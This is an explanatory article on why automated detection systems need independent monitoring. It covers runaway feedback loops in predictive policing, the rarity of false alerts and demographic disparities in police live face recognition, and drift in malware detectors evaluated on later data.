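*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the process to a model simple enough to solve. In the model, a police officer covers two districts, A and B, and an urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B.

1. Each morning the officer draws a ball at random, goes to the district of that colour and puts the ball back.
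2. If the officer finds a crime there, a new ball of the same colour goes into the urn.
3. If the officer finds nothing, the urn stays as it was.

Suppose that the two districts have exactly the same amount of crime, and that the officer finds a crime on half of all visits to either. For historical reasons, the urn starts with six balls for A and four for B. The first six days might go like this:

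| Day | A's share of the balls | Officer goes to | Crime found | Balls afterwards (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | A | Yes | 7, 4 |
| 2 | 64% | A | No | 7, 4 |
| 3 | 64% | B | Yes | 7, 5 |
| 4 | 58% | A | Yes | 8, 5 |
| 5 | 62% | A | Yes | 9, 5 |
| 6 | 64% | B | No | 9, 5 |

On day 1 the chance of a new ball for A was 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and for B it was 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. New balls therefore tend to arrive in a ratio of six to four, the ratio already in the urn, so nothing pulls A's share back towards the true value of 50%. If the officer chose the district by tossing a fair coin, new balls would arrive equally often for both districts and the old imbalance would fade.

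In any one run, A's share eventually settles at a level determined by chance. Ensign and colleagues use the known result that this final share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. With six and four, the draws average 60%, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. About one run in five ends within five points of an even split, and one in four ends with B receiving more patrols than A. A larger archive reduces this spread. With 600 and 400 balls, the standard deviation is 1.5 points, so the force will keep sending close to 60% of its patrols to A indefinitely because it did so in the past.

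If the crime rates differ at all, the district with the higher rate eventually gets all the patrols, whatever the starting numbers. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, an officer finds a crime on 11% of visits to one district and 10% of visits to the other. An accurate system would send about 52% of patrols to the first district, but the urn model eventually sends all of them there.

The balls behave like money in two savings accounts, one paying 11% interest and the other 10%. The better account will eventually hold almost all the money, but very slowly. The smaller account has to grow about a thousandfold before the ratio between the two doubles. A force that started with an even split and a few balls of each colour would need to record thousands of crimes before one colour made up two thirds of the balls. For districts this similar, the mathematical limit is a poor guide to what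 would happen over the length of a career.

Patrols concentrate faster when regions differ more and when the software discards old records sooner. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland regions with the most recorded incidents (609 and 379), removing 1% of the balls from the urn after each day to represent discarded records. According to the drug-use estimates, the region with more incidents should have received 56.7% of the patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, its share converged to 100%.

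### Discarding some discoveries

The distortion arises because the number of crimes found in a district depends on how often the officer visits as well as on the crime rate. Ensign and colleagues correct for the visits by drawing a second ball from the urn whenever the officer finds a crime. They add the new record only if that ball has the other district's colour, so the more often the officer visits a district, the less likely a crime found there is to be added.

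If A's share of the balls is s, the chance that a day adds a ball is as follows:

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Without the correction | s · λ_A | (1 − s) · λ_B |
| With the correction | s · λ_A · (1 − s) | (1 − s) · λ_B · s |

λ_A and λ_B are the chances of finding a crime on a visit. With the correction, the factor s(1 − s) appears on both sides, so new balls arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B, which is the ratio of the true crime rates. For the 60:40 urn, 1,000 days at that split would look like this:

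| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 600 | 400 |
| Crimes found | 300 | 200 |
| Share of them kept | 40% | 60% |
| Records added | 120 | 120 |

The records for A and B now grow at the same rate, as they should. But the force ignores 260 of 500 genuine discoveries when it plans patrols, so the urn's contents change slowly. At about one kept record every four days, it takes about a year to add 90 balls, which brings the expected contents to 51 for A and 49 for B. At a 90:10 split, the correction discards 82% of discoveries. Survey statisticians waste less data by keeping every record and weighting it by one over the chance of a visit, a method Ensign and colleagues also mention. In the 60:40 urn, a crime found in A would count as 1/0.6, or about 1.7, and one found in B as 1/0.4, or 2.5.

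The same filter worked on PredPol's algorithm without any change to its formula. Over 300 simulated years, predictions from unfiltered records swung wildly and did not settle at the right split. Predictions from filtered records still fluctuated considerably, but around the right split.

The correction adjusts only for how often officers visit. Suppose the districts have equal crime, but officers in A search twice as many people per shift and find twice as many offences. The corrected urn then settles at 67% for A, because the correction does not distinguish more searching from more crime. The correction also requires every district to have some chance of a visit. If officers are sent only to the top 20 boxes on a map, nobody visits the box ranked 21st, so there are no records from it to reweight.

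### Crimes that residents report

Many of the crimes in police records come from phone calls by residents, who call whether or not a patrol is nearby. Let w be the weight of these reports and 1 − w the weight of officers' discoveries. A now gains wλ_A every day, and (1 − w)λ_A more when the officer goes there. Its share settles at the value of s for which new records arrive in the same proportion:

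s = λ_A(w + (1 − w)s) / [λ_A(w + (1 − w)s) + λ_B(w + (1 − w)(1 − s))]

If the two crime rates are equal, the answer is 50% for any w above zero. Even a trickle of reports eventually erases the starting imbalance. If the rates differ, some distortion remains. For Oakland's two busiest regions, with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, the formula gives these results:

| Weight of residents' reports | Long-run share of patrols in the busier region |
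|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 100% | 56.7% (the true share) |

Ensign and colleagues stress that reports reduce the runaway effect without removing it. At equal weights, the remaining error is only about three percentage points, much less than the error in most crime statistics. In their simulations, however, PredPol's own algorithm appeared prone to runaway feedback even with many reports. Filtering the discoveries again brought the algorithm close to the right split.

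The calculation assumes that residents report the same fraction of crimes everywhere. Lum and Isaac note that reporting depends on how much people trust the police. If residents of A report half as many of their crimes as residents of B, a system that uses only reports will send A a third of the patrols when it should send half. This error sends too few police to the district that trusts them less, the opposite of what happened in the Oakland simulation.

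### Why the force's own log looks fine

An analyst might check the 60:40 urn by comparing its predictions with the crimes recorded the following month. The urn predicts 60% of crime in A, and about 60% of the new records come from A. Had the urn started at 90:10, it would have predicted 90%, and about 90% of the records would have come from A. When crime rates are equal, new records match almost any split, so the system looks perfectly calibrated against the log. A CUSUM chart of A's share would also stay flat, since each week resembles the last.

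A fixed baseline from before the software arrived helps with only part of the problem. Operators can use it to see A's share climb from 60% to 80%. But if the share was 60% from the start because officers had always favoured A, the old records contain the same error as the new ones, and comparing them shows no drift.

The log is more useful if the force also records patrol time in each area and whether each crime came from an officer or a caller. The force can then calculate officers' finds per visit, which in the example is one half in both areas (300 finds on 600 visits to A and 200 finds on 400 visits to B). It can also track the two sources separately. If A's share of officers' finds rises while its share of calls stays level, the patrols are a more likely explanation than a rise in crime. Finds per visit are still an imperfect guide, because officers choose whom to stop and may go to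 A at night and B at lunchtime.

### Baselines from outside the loop

Random patrols give the cleanest comparison. The force makes a fraction of its visits at random places and times, and estimates crime rates from those visits alone. This is like reviewing a random sample of low-scoring clips from the car park. Suppose the example force makes ten visits a day and assigns one of them at random. After a year it has about 180 random visits to each district, enough to distinguish a find rate of 50% from one of 65%, but not from one of 55%. Patrols in real cities find crimes far less often, so a real force would need many more visits or much larger areas.

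Police chiefs may object that random patrols waste officers' time. Mohler and colleagues cite earlier research in which random patrol had a negligible effect on crime, because it sends officers to places where little happens. But the lottery can favour likely hotspots, provided that every area keeps some known chance of a visit and the analyst weights the finds to account for those chances.

In a victim survey, interviewers ask a random sample of residents what crimes they have suffered, including crimes they did not report to the police, so the results do not depend on patrols. The US National Crime Victimization Survey does this nationally, but Lum and Isaac found nothing comparable for neighbourhoods. If 3% of households suffer a burglary in a year, interviewers need about 1,100 households to estimate the rate to within one percentage point. A sample that large is feasible for a district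 but impossible for a 150-metre box. Drug use usually has no victim to interview, so the Oakland study relied on a health survey.

Reports from residents are cheaper, arrive daily and include an address. They are a good baseline for burglary and car theft, which people often report to claim insurance, but a poor one for offences that residents rarely report. *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, from the think tank R Street, mentions a 2023 analysis that compared about 23,600 Geolitica predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with reported crimes and found almost no matches. Any method that has to predict crime in a small area during a single shift will usually miss, so a fairer test is whether the software does better than an experienced analyst.

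### The Los Angeles trial

Mohler and colleagues tested that in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day a crime analyst and the algorithm separately chose 20 boxes for each shift. Once both maps were ready, a random number decided which one officers would receive. The maps had the same format, and neither the officers nor their commanders knew about the two methods. The trial covered 510 days, 249 with the algorithm's map and 261 with the analyst's.

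The researchers measured accuracy using "silent" predictions in one Los Angeles division and, for 58 days, in Kent, England. No officer received these predictions, so they could not lead patrols to prevent or discover the crimes being counted. The algorithm's boxes captured 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts' boxes, which is good evidence that the algorithm predicted recorded crime better than the analysts did.

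The evidence on prevention is weaker. At the average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% with the analysts'. Only the first figure was statistically significant, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the two effects differed. Patrol time was also not random, because officers visited the boxes when they had time to spare. They have less spare time on days with a lot of crime, so part of the apparent benefit might have come from quiet days.

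The trial also targeted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler argue that victims report most of these crimes, so any feedback would favour places where people call for help. The urn model largely supports this point. Oakland's drug arrests, by contrast, depended heavily on where officers went.

Their study compared arrests in the same trial. The proportions of black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the days with the algorithm's maps and the analyst's days, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but the algorithm had also picked boxes with more crime. Arrests per recorded crime were about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third.

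The trial answers a narrower question than the one Lum and Isaac raised. It compared the algorithm with human analysts working from the same police data, so it would have found no difference if both had sent officers to minority neighbourhoods too often. It had no independent measure of crime. It was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop, because an analyst chose the boxes on half the days and the trial lasted at most 239 days in any division. When the 172-day trial in the Foothill division ended, 193 of the 365 days in the algorithm's data were from before it began. Brantingham and Mohler were co-founders and directors of PredPol, which is a reason to want others to replicate the trial.

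One independent trial of different software had a less favourable result. The RAND Corporation evaluated a model that the police department in Shreveport, Louisiana, had built, and found no meaningful fall in property crime compared with similar areas that did not use it, according to R Street.

### Forces that stopped, and new maps

Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, after the police department's inspector general found too little data to tell whether it reduced crime. Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol was founded, banned predictive policing the same year. Chicago had already ended its "heat list" of people thought likely to shoot someone or be shot. In 2024, the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, settled a lawsuit by agreeing never to revive its programme of repeated visits to residents flagged by an algorithm.

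The Geolitica brand is gone, but SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, took over its clients and now sells prediction as part of a larger package. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned systems that forecast crime by profiling individuals, but the ban does not cover forecasts about streets. In the United States, prediction about individuals continues. A September 2026 post on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page reports 404 Media's finding that Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial records to choose drivers for local police to stop. If the results of those stops are used to choose later drivers, the data will include no results for drivers whom nobody stopped.

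Britain is expanding its use of crime maps. In August 2025 ministers announced a map for England and Wales that would predict where knife crime and other offences are likely to occur, with £4 million for prototypes and full operation by 2030. The UK government's *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike* lists criminal records, the locations of past incidents and the behaviour of known offenders among the data the map might use. A second phase, announced in April 2026, is to produce a street-level map and pilot schemes that aim to cut targeted local crime by 30%, starting with knife crime, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *UKRI Launch a £50m Research and Innovation Programme* (2026).

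Police are already using a simpler map to direct patrols. According to the UK government's *Knife crime hotspots to see surge in police operations*, the Home Office has given police a tool that identifies knife-crime hotspots down to 0.1 square kilometres, and 27 forces share £26 million for extra patrols, cameras, facial recognition and metal-detecting arches in those hotspots. More searches will probably turn up more knives. If the next map counts those knives as new crime, the same hotspots will look worse even if fewer people are being stabbed. Hospital admissions for stab wounds do not depend on where officers search, so each force could check its map against them, at least for areas large enough to have more than a handful of cases.

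## Police face recognition: detecting change when errors are rare

A police force that uses live face recognition often learns within minutes whether an alert was right, because an officer stops the person and checks who they are. Predictive policing doesn't get this regular feedback on whether its predictions were right. But false face recognition alerts are so rare that their rate can double without anyone noticing for a year, and nobody finds out about the wanted people who walk past without setting off an alert.

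A camera films a street, and software finds each face and compares it with the photographs on a watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and officers nearby receive an alert if it reaches the threshold. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, draws up a new watchlist for every deployment, no more than 24 hours beforehand, and deletes it afterwards, according to its *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*.

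### The Metropolitan Police's log

The force publishes one row of figures per deployment in *MPS LFR Deployments 2026*. Each row gives the place, date, duration, watchlist size, threshold, estimated number of faces seen, total alerts, true alerts, false alerts and arrests. The table shows the totals of those rows next to the latest annual figures, which come from Jacques (2025), *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, and the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*.

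| | September 2024 to September 2025 | 6 January to 7 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 203 | 248 |
| Faces seen | over 3 million | about 4.07 million |
| Alerts | 2,077 | 2,435 |
| Confirmed false alerts | 10 | 13 |
| Arrests | 962 | 1,266 |

The number of false alerts per month and the number of faces both roughly doubled between the two periods, so the false positive rate stayed at a little over three per million. An analyst who charted only the count of false alerts would have looked for a fault that probably did not exist.

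Dividing false alerts by all alerts, instead of by faces scanned, gives a rate that depends on how many wanted people happen to pass the cameras. In 2026 about 0.5% of the Metropolitan Police's alerts were false. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that the British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and got one alert, which was false. That is 100% of its alerts, but its rate per face, about one in 330,000, is almost exactly the same as the Metropolitan Police's.

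With so few errors, clerical details matter too. Three rows of the 2026 log leave six alerts unclassified. Three led to arrests and were presumably correct, but if the other three were false, the number of false alerts would rise from 13 to 16. The log also contains almost 40 alerts marked true but "unconfirmed". If a third of those were mistakes, the original count of 13 would double.

### The volunteers of 2022

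The force's accuracy baseline comes from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes how some 400 volunteers, mostly hired extras and police cadets, repeatedly walked past the cameras at four police deployments in London and one in Cardiff. The volunteers were not on the police's own watchlists. The researchers later ran the saved footage against 178,000 custody photographs, which did not include the volunteers, so any match with a volunteer was false. They then added the volunteers' photographs and counted how often the software recognised them. Each test covered about 4,000 walks.

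| Threshold | Walks on which the software recognised the volunteer | Walks with a false alert | Volunteers with a false alert (Asian, Black, white) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | none | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 2, 4, 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 4, 11, 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 8, 22, 3 |

The study's headline recognition rate, 89%, is for a threshold of 0.60 and looser settings for finding faces. The Metropolitan Police used 0.64 in every deployment in the 2026 log, and at that threshold the software missed about one volunteer in five. Mansfield reports recognition rates by group only at 0.60, where they ranged from 83% for Black women to 91% for Asian women, and warns that these rates can change with the threshold.

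The difference between Black women (83%) and everyone else (90%) narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051), but this is weak evidence that the rates are equal. The test included 60 Black women, and recognition varied widely from person to person, so it had an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap was about ten percentage points or more.

The test is an even weaker baseline for false alerts. If an event doesn't occur in 4,000 independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 4,000 (at 95% confidence). Scaling that upper limit from the test's 178,000 photographs to the 18,000 or so on a current watchlist gives one false alert per 13,000 faces, or about 300 in the first eight months of 2026. The force recorded 13, so its false alerts could have increased twentyfold and still been consistent with the laboratory's result. The force's own log is therefore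 a better baseline for false alerts.

### Changes that need no retraining

If q is the chance that a passer-by falsely matches one particular photograph, the chance of a false alert from a watchlist of N photographs is approximately

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ ≈ N · q

as long as the result is small. Doubling the watchlist therefore doubles the false alerts. The Metropolitan Police's list grew from 16,843 photographs on 6 January 2026 to 18,479 on 7 September, which by itself should raise the false positive rate by about 10%. Who is on the list matters as well, because q varies between pairs of people.

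Accuracy can change when the supplier replaces the algorithm. Mansfield reports that an earlier version of NEC's NeoFace had a recognition rate of about 72% and one false alert per 1,000 people, with watchlists of 2,000 to 4,000. The version tested in 2022 had a recognition rate of 89% and one false alert per 6,000 people, with a watchlist of 10,000.

Switching suppliers can change who gets missed even when average accuracy stays the same. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), researchers ran the 2022 footage through a rival product. At a threshold of 55 on its own scale, the product also recognised 89% of volunteers, with one false alert per 5,700 people for a watchlist of 18,000. But it did best on Black men (94%) and worst on white men (86%), whereas NeoFace had done worst on Black women. Neither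 pattern was statistically significant.

Cameras and crowds can have effects of similar size. On the Cardiff day the temperature reached 33 °C and the cameras failed. The police installed a replacement without the usual adjustments, and faces in its footage were smaller and less often turned towards the lens. When the researchers ran that footage at the default settings, recognition was significantly lower. It recovered when they changed the settings to allow for smaller and more angled faces. Across all five deployments, recognition was 91% when the street was fairly quiet and 85% when it was crowded. On the busiest day it fell to 77% for people under 170 cm, probably because taller people hid them from the camera.

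The Metropolitan Police plans to extend its use of fixed cameras in the West End, with staff watching the feeds remotely. An operator should treat the change as a new installation and test the system again, even if the software stays the same.

### When ten errors become twenty

Suppose a force expects ten false alerts a year. If they occur independently, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly k events when λ are expected is

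P(k) = e^(−λ) · λᵏ / k!

When a system averages 10 false alerts a year (λ = 10), chance alone produces 16 or more in 4.9% of years and 15 or more in 8.3%. A one-sided 5% test checks only for increases and has at most a 5% chance of signalling one when the true rate hasn't changed, so its threshold here is 16 false alerts. If the true rate doubles to 20 a year, the count reaches that threshold about 84% of the time.

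The table repeats the calculation for a single quarter, and for a group of people who account for a fifth of the false alerts.

| Count | Expected | Alarm at | Chance of detecting a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, one year | 10 | 16 | 84% |
| Everyone, one quarter | 2.5 | 6 | 38% |
| The group, one year | 2 | 6 | 21% |
| The group, one quarter | 0.5 | 3 | 8% |

Quarterly checks have an 86% chance of producing at least one alarm over the four quarters after a doubling, about the same as the annual test. However, they increase the chance of a false alarm during a year without any change from 5% to 16%.

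For the smaller group, the force would need five years of data to get back to 84%. Or it could aim to detect only much larger changes within a year, such as a fourfold increase, which would set off the alarm 81% of the time.

The test is weaker than even these figures suggest, because they treat the expected ten false alerts as known. In practice, the expected number is usually last year's count, which could easily have been six or fifteen instead of ten. If the analyst allows for this by comparing two years with the same number of faces, the second year needs 20 false alerts to be significantly worse than a first year with ten. When the true rate has doubled, the count reaches 20 only 53% of the time.

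Scanning more faces makes a change in the error rate easier to detect. At its 2026 pace, the Metropolitan Police would scan about six million faces a year and expect about 20 false alerts. If that expectation were right, a yearly test would detect a doubling of the false alert rate about 97% of the time, but by then twice as many people as expected would have been wrongly flagged.

### Eight of the ten were Black

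Of the ten people who set off false alerts in the year to September 2025, eight were Black. The force said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant, according to the BBC.

Whether that is right depends on what share of the people who walked past were Black, and the deployment log has no column for ethnicity. If the share was 30%, a result of at least eight out of ten would happen by chance in about one in 630 such years. At 40% it would be one in 81, and at 50% about one in 18. So the result is unremarkable only if about half the faces belonged to Black people, which is far above their share of London's population. The share may well be above average, because the force chooses particular streets. The calculation also assumes the ten events were independent, but one person can set off several. In the 2022 test, the same volunteer set off both false alerts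 at a threshold of 0.62.

A disparity could come from the watchlist as well as from the algorithm. If false matches tend to occur between people of the same ethnicity, a list with many Black people on it will produce more false alerts for Black passers-by. It would then be up to the officers who compile the list to fix the disparity.

The 2022 test suggests that provoking errors with a huge watchlist and a low threshold would settle the matter faster than waiting for more false alerts on the street. At a threshold of 0.60, only six volunteers had false alerts, too few for a significant difference between groups. At 0.56, 33 did, and 22 of them were Black, although Black volunteers made only 29% of the walks. Applying this result to a threshold of 0.64 means assuming that the disparity also exists there, on a smaller scale. That seems likely, since both counts come from the same distribution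 of scores, but the test had no errors at 0.64 to confirm it.

### Wanted people who set off no alert

When the system fails to recognise someone on the watchlist, officers see no alert, and the log records only one more face in the estimated total. No one can search for the mistake later, either. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, told Sky News in *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras* (2026) that the system immediately and automatically deletes images that do not match.

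Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) records a six-hour deployment at Manchester Airport on 15 January, with 9,257 photographs on the watchlist and no alerts. The entry would look the same whether nobody on the list came through the airport that morning or several people did and the cameras missed them. The absence of correct alerts in the British Transport Police's pilot is ambiguous in the same way.

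Volunteers solve this problem because the researchers know when each of them walked past. In 2022 every volunteer wore a badge with a barcode, which staff scanned after each walk. The recognition rate was the number of walks with a correct match divided by the number of scans. The researchers also noticed the trouble with the replacement camera in Cardiff this way, and a log of alerts could hardly have revealed it.

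The number of volunteers matters more than the number of walks, because software that misses someone once is more likely to miss the same person again. The margin of error for the recognition rate was about two percentage points, but it would have been about one if all 4,000 walks had been independent. A force that wanted a cheaper check could send 50 volunteers past its cameras ten times each. The margin would then be between five and six points, small enough to reveal a badly placed camera but not a modest gap in recognition rates between two ethnic groups.

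Testing with volunteers probably makes the system look better than it is. The researchers photographed them in good light at about the time of the test and asked them not to look down at their phones as they walked towards the cameras. A custody photograph may be years old. All five test days were also sunny. If the system still recognised 79% of the watchlisted people who passed it on the street, the Metropolitan Police's cameras would have missed someone on the watchlist about 640 times in the first eight months of 2026.

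### A database search and the Essex cameras

In 2025 and 2026, tests found unequal results in two British systems already in use. The first was the Police National Database, where forces search stored photographs for a match to a still image, such as one from a security camera. The Home Office commissioned the test, and the laboratory reported it in *Facial Recognition Technologies* in October 2025. DIGIT reports that at a lower threshold setting, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects.

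The rate for Black subjects was therefore more than 100 times that for white subjects. Because the errors were common, a routine test of 200 searches per group would have exposed the gap, with about 11 false matches for Black subjects and probably none for white subjects.

According to the Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, the department bought a replacement algorithm, which at suitable settings showed no significant difference between groups, and planned to try it in operation in early 2026. Police also reissued their guidance on checking matches by hand. It is less clear how long the problem had lasted. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, called it "historical bias" in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), but did not say when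 it began. The ICO had heard of the problem only the week before the statement, and said it was disappointed not to have learned earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

The second case concerned live cameras. *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, by Wilding and Booth, reports that Essex Police, which uses Corsight software, paused its deployments after a study by Cambridge academics, and that the ICO made the pause public in March 2026. The test used 188 volunteers during a real deployment. Particle.news' *Essex Police Pause Live Facial Recognition After Bias Findings* reports that the system was more likely to recognise Black participants than others, and men than women, and that false alerts were extremely rare.

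The cameras were more likely to correctly recognise Black people on the watchlist, so a white person on it had a better chance of walking past unnoticed. Wilding and Booth write that the cameras were more likely to "target" Black people, which could suggest wrongful stops. Operators could not have found the disparity from a log of alerts. The laboratory's test of Corsight software found a similar disparity, with correct recognition rates of 94% for Black men and 86% for white men. If equal numbers of wanted men from the two groups walked past, 52% of the resulting alerts would be for Black men. The make-up of the watchlist could easily have a larger effect on that share.

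Essex had been using the technology since at least 19 October 2024, when a false alert led to an internal review that Essex Police (2026) list among their evidence. By the time the pause became public, the force had scanned 2.5 million people, according to Big Brother Watch (2026), a civil liberties group. It is unknown whether the disparity existed throughout, because showing that would require a comparable test from the beginning. Essex said that a second academic review had reached a different conclusion. Big Brother Watch's *Essex Police to resume deploying facial recognition following bias risks* (2026) reports that the force revised its policies, updated the software and prepared to resume. An update made in response to bias is a reason to repeat the volunteer test, since it may also have changed the false positive rate.

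### Whether the present checks are enough

The Metropolitan Police consider their system highly accurate and say they keep the demographic figures under careful review. The force won a judicial review in April 2026, when the court found its policy compatible with human rights law. That ruling does not establish whether next year's software will miss more people.

The ICO told Sky News that all forces should routinely test for bias from the technology, the training data or the watchlist. Its audits of five forces produced 107 recommendations, including checks on accuracy, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. In August 2026 the ICO urged other forces using the technology to follow the recommendations, as Muncaster (2026) reports in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance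 in Facial Recognition Roll*.

Big Brother Watch says it warned, almost a year before the Essex pause, that the force was not checking its algorithm's accuracy. The group opposes live face recognition altogether, so better testing would not satisfy it. It is also concerned about errors. According to the South East Londoner, officers in London held a man named Thompson for 30 minutes after a false alert, although he showed them several identity documents. In February 2026 Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, called for an immediate pause, citing the lack of clear legal authority and the effect on Black and brown communities (London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026)).

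The evidence favours the ICO on the narrower question of detecting change. The Metropolitan Police's log can reveal a large overall rise in false alerts, but not a rise in missed matches, and it would take years to show a doubling of false alerts for one ethnic group. Repeated volunteer tests using a force's actual cameras and threshold would supply much of the missing information.

A tighter limit on false alerts would also help. National police guidance suggests keeping the false positive rate below one in 1,000 in most deployments, and the laboratory uses that figure to judge whether differences between groups matter. The Metropolitan Police's rate in 2026 was about one in 313,000, so it could rise 300-fold before exceeding that limit. By then the force would be stopping or scrutinising about 500 innocent people a month.

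## Malware and fraud detectors whose true answers arrive late

Officers on the street can usually confirm or reject a face recognition alert within minutes. A company that screens files for malware, or malicious software, may wait weeks for antivirus makers to agree on what a file does, and a bank may wait months for a customer to dispute a payment. Until then, the operator has only scores and alerts, and both can look normal while the detector gets worse.

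### A steady ranking and an unsteady threshold

BODMAS is a research collection of timestamped malicious and harmless Windows programs. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) trained a model on three months of this data and tested it on each of the next eleven months. Canale set the alert threshold so that 0.1% of harmless files in the training period would trigger an alert, then kept it fixed. Canale retrained a second model every month.

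| Month | ROC-AUC, original model | False alerts per million harmless files, original | Malware caught, original | False alerts per million, retrained | Malware caught, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.9993 | 500 | 97.8% | 500 | 97.8% |
| January 2020 | 0.9995 | 3,500 | 98.5% | 3,400 | 99.1% |
| February 2020 | 0.9986 | 6,200 | 98.6% | 300 | 95.9% |
| May 2020 | 0.9998 | 500 | 97.6% | 800 | 99.2% |
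| July 2020 | 0.9995 | 600 | 96.2% | 1,900 | 99.5% |
| September 2020 | 0.9997 | 1,000 | 96.2% | 1,200 | 99.5% |

ROC-AUC, called AUROC in the sepsis studies, measures how reliably malicious files score higher than harmless ones. It never fell below 0.9986. The threshold should have produced 1,000 false alerts per million harmless files, but it produced 3,500 in January and 6,200 in February. In those two months, analysts would have had several times as many false alerts to review as they had planned for. By May the rate had fallen to 500 per million.

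ROC-AUC barely falls after such a change because it averages over the whole ranking. In February, 98.6% of the malware scored above the threshold, so a harmless file that climbs to just above the threshold outranks only the remaining 1.4%. If 5,200 harmless files in every million do this, ROC-AUC falls by at most 0.0052 × 0.014, or about 0.00007, while the number of false alerts grows sixfold.

Suppose a company receives one malicious file for every 1,000 harmless ones. About half of its alerts would be real at the planned false-positive rate, but only about one in seven at February's rate. Canale advises operators to monitor the threshold's alert rate as well as ROC-AUC. Operators can measure the alert rate without knowing the true answers, and in this example it would have risen from about 2,000 alerts per million files to 7,200. A real wave of malware would also raise it, so someone still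 has to check a sample of the alerts.

Some of the malware also came from families (groups of related programs) that were absent from the model's training data. These families' share of each month's malware grew from 1.3% in November to 18% in July. The model caught 70% to 96% of their malware, depending on the month, compared with 97% to 99% of the malware from families it had trained on. In September, unseen families made up 12% of the malware but about a third of what the model missed.

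Monthly retraining helped, but unevenly. In February it cut false alerts from the original model's 6,200 per million to 300, but raised the share of malware missed from 1.4% to 4.1%. In July the retrained model raised three times as many false alerts as the original but missed far less malware. In January retraining barely changed the number of false alerts, perhaps because the earlier months contained too few files like the new ones. An operator who retrains therefore has to measure both error rates for every version.

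### Training on the past and testing on the future

Canale tested the model only on files from after its training period. Many malware studies have not. In *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) measured how much difference this makes. They collected 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious, and evaluated Drebin, a well-known detector, in two ways.

One evaluation was ten-fold cross-validation, the usual method. The researcher shuffles all the apps, divides them into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has been tested on. A detector may then be tested on an app from 2015 after training on closely related apps from 2017, which no detector in 2015 could have done. In the other evaluation, the team trained Drebin on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the following four years.

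They scored the results with F1, which combines precision (the share of alerts that are right) and recall (the share of malware caught):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Drebin's F1 was 0.85 in cross-validation, which shuffled the apps, and 0.47 when the apps were kept in time order. A neural network using the same inputs fell from 0.84 to 0.36. Part of the gap may be due to the amount of training data, because cross-validation trained the detectors on about 233,000 apps and the time-ordered test trained them on one year's worth. But a newly deployed detector also has only past data to learn from, so its buyer should expect the lower figure.

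Kan and colleagues set three conditions for a realistic test:

- Every training file must be older than every test file.
- The harmless and malicious files in each test period must come from the same period. Otherwise the detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by functions that Android introduced between the two dates.
- The share of malware in the test must match the share in real use.

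The last condition matters because precision depends on how common malware is. Suppose a detector catches 60% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps. If 10% of the apps are malicious, 57% of its alerts are right and its F1 is 0.59. If 90% are malicious, 99% of the same detector's alerts are right and its F1 rises to 0.75. Unrealistic tests do not always inflate scores, however. Drebin scored only 0.30 when the harmless and malicious apps came from different periods.

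Even the time-ordered test was easier than real use in one respect. The team counted an app as harmless if no antivirus engine had flagged it and as malicious if at least four had. They left out apps with one to three flags, which made up about 9% of the collection they drew on. A live detector has to score those apps too, and new malware may have no flags on its first day.

### Seventy models, updated every week

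Malware changes so fast that some companies continually retrain their detectors. *Shooting the moving target* (Arun and Arnaldo, 2019) describes how the security company PatternEx did this. Its platform held 70 detection models and updated each of them weekly. It also held 27 reference datasets, called golden datasets, each with examples of one kind of attack and a representative sample of harmless activity. When a customer's analyst contributed a new example, the platform added it to the right dataset, retrained the affected models and sent them to more than 30 sites.

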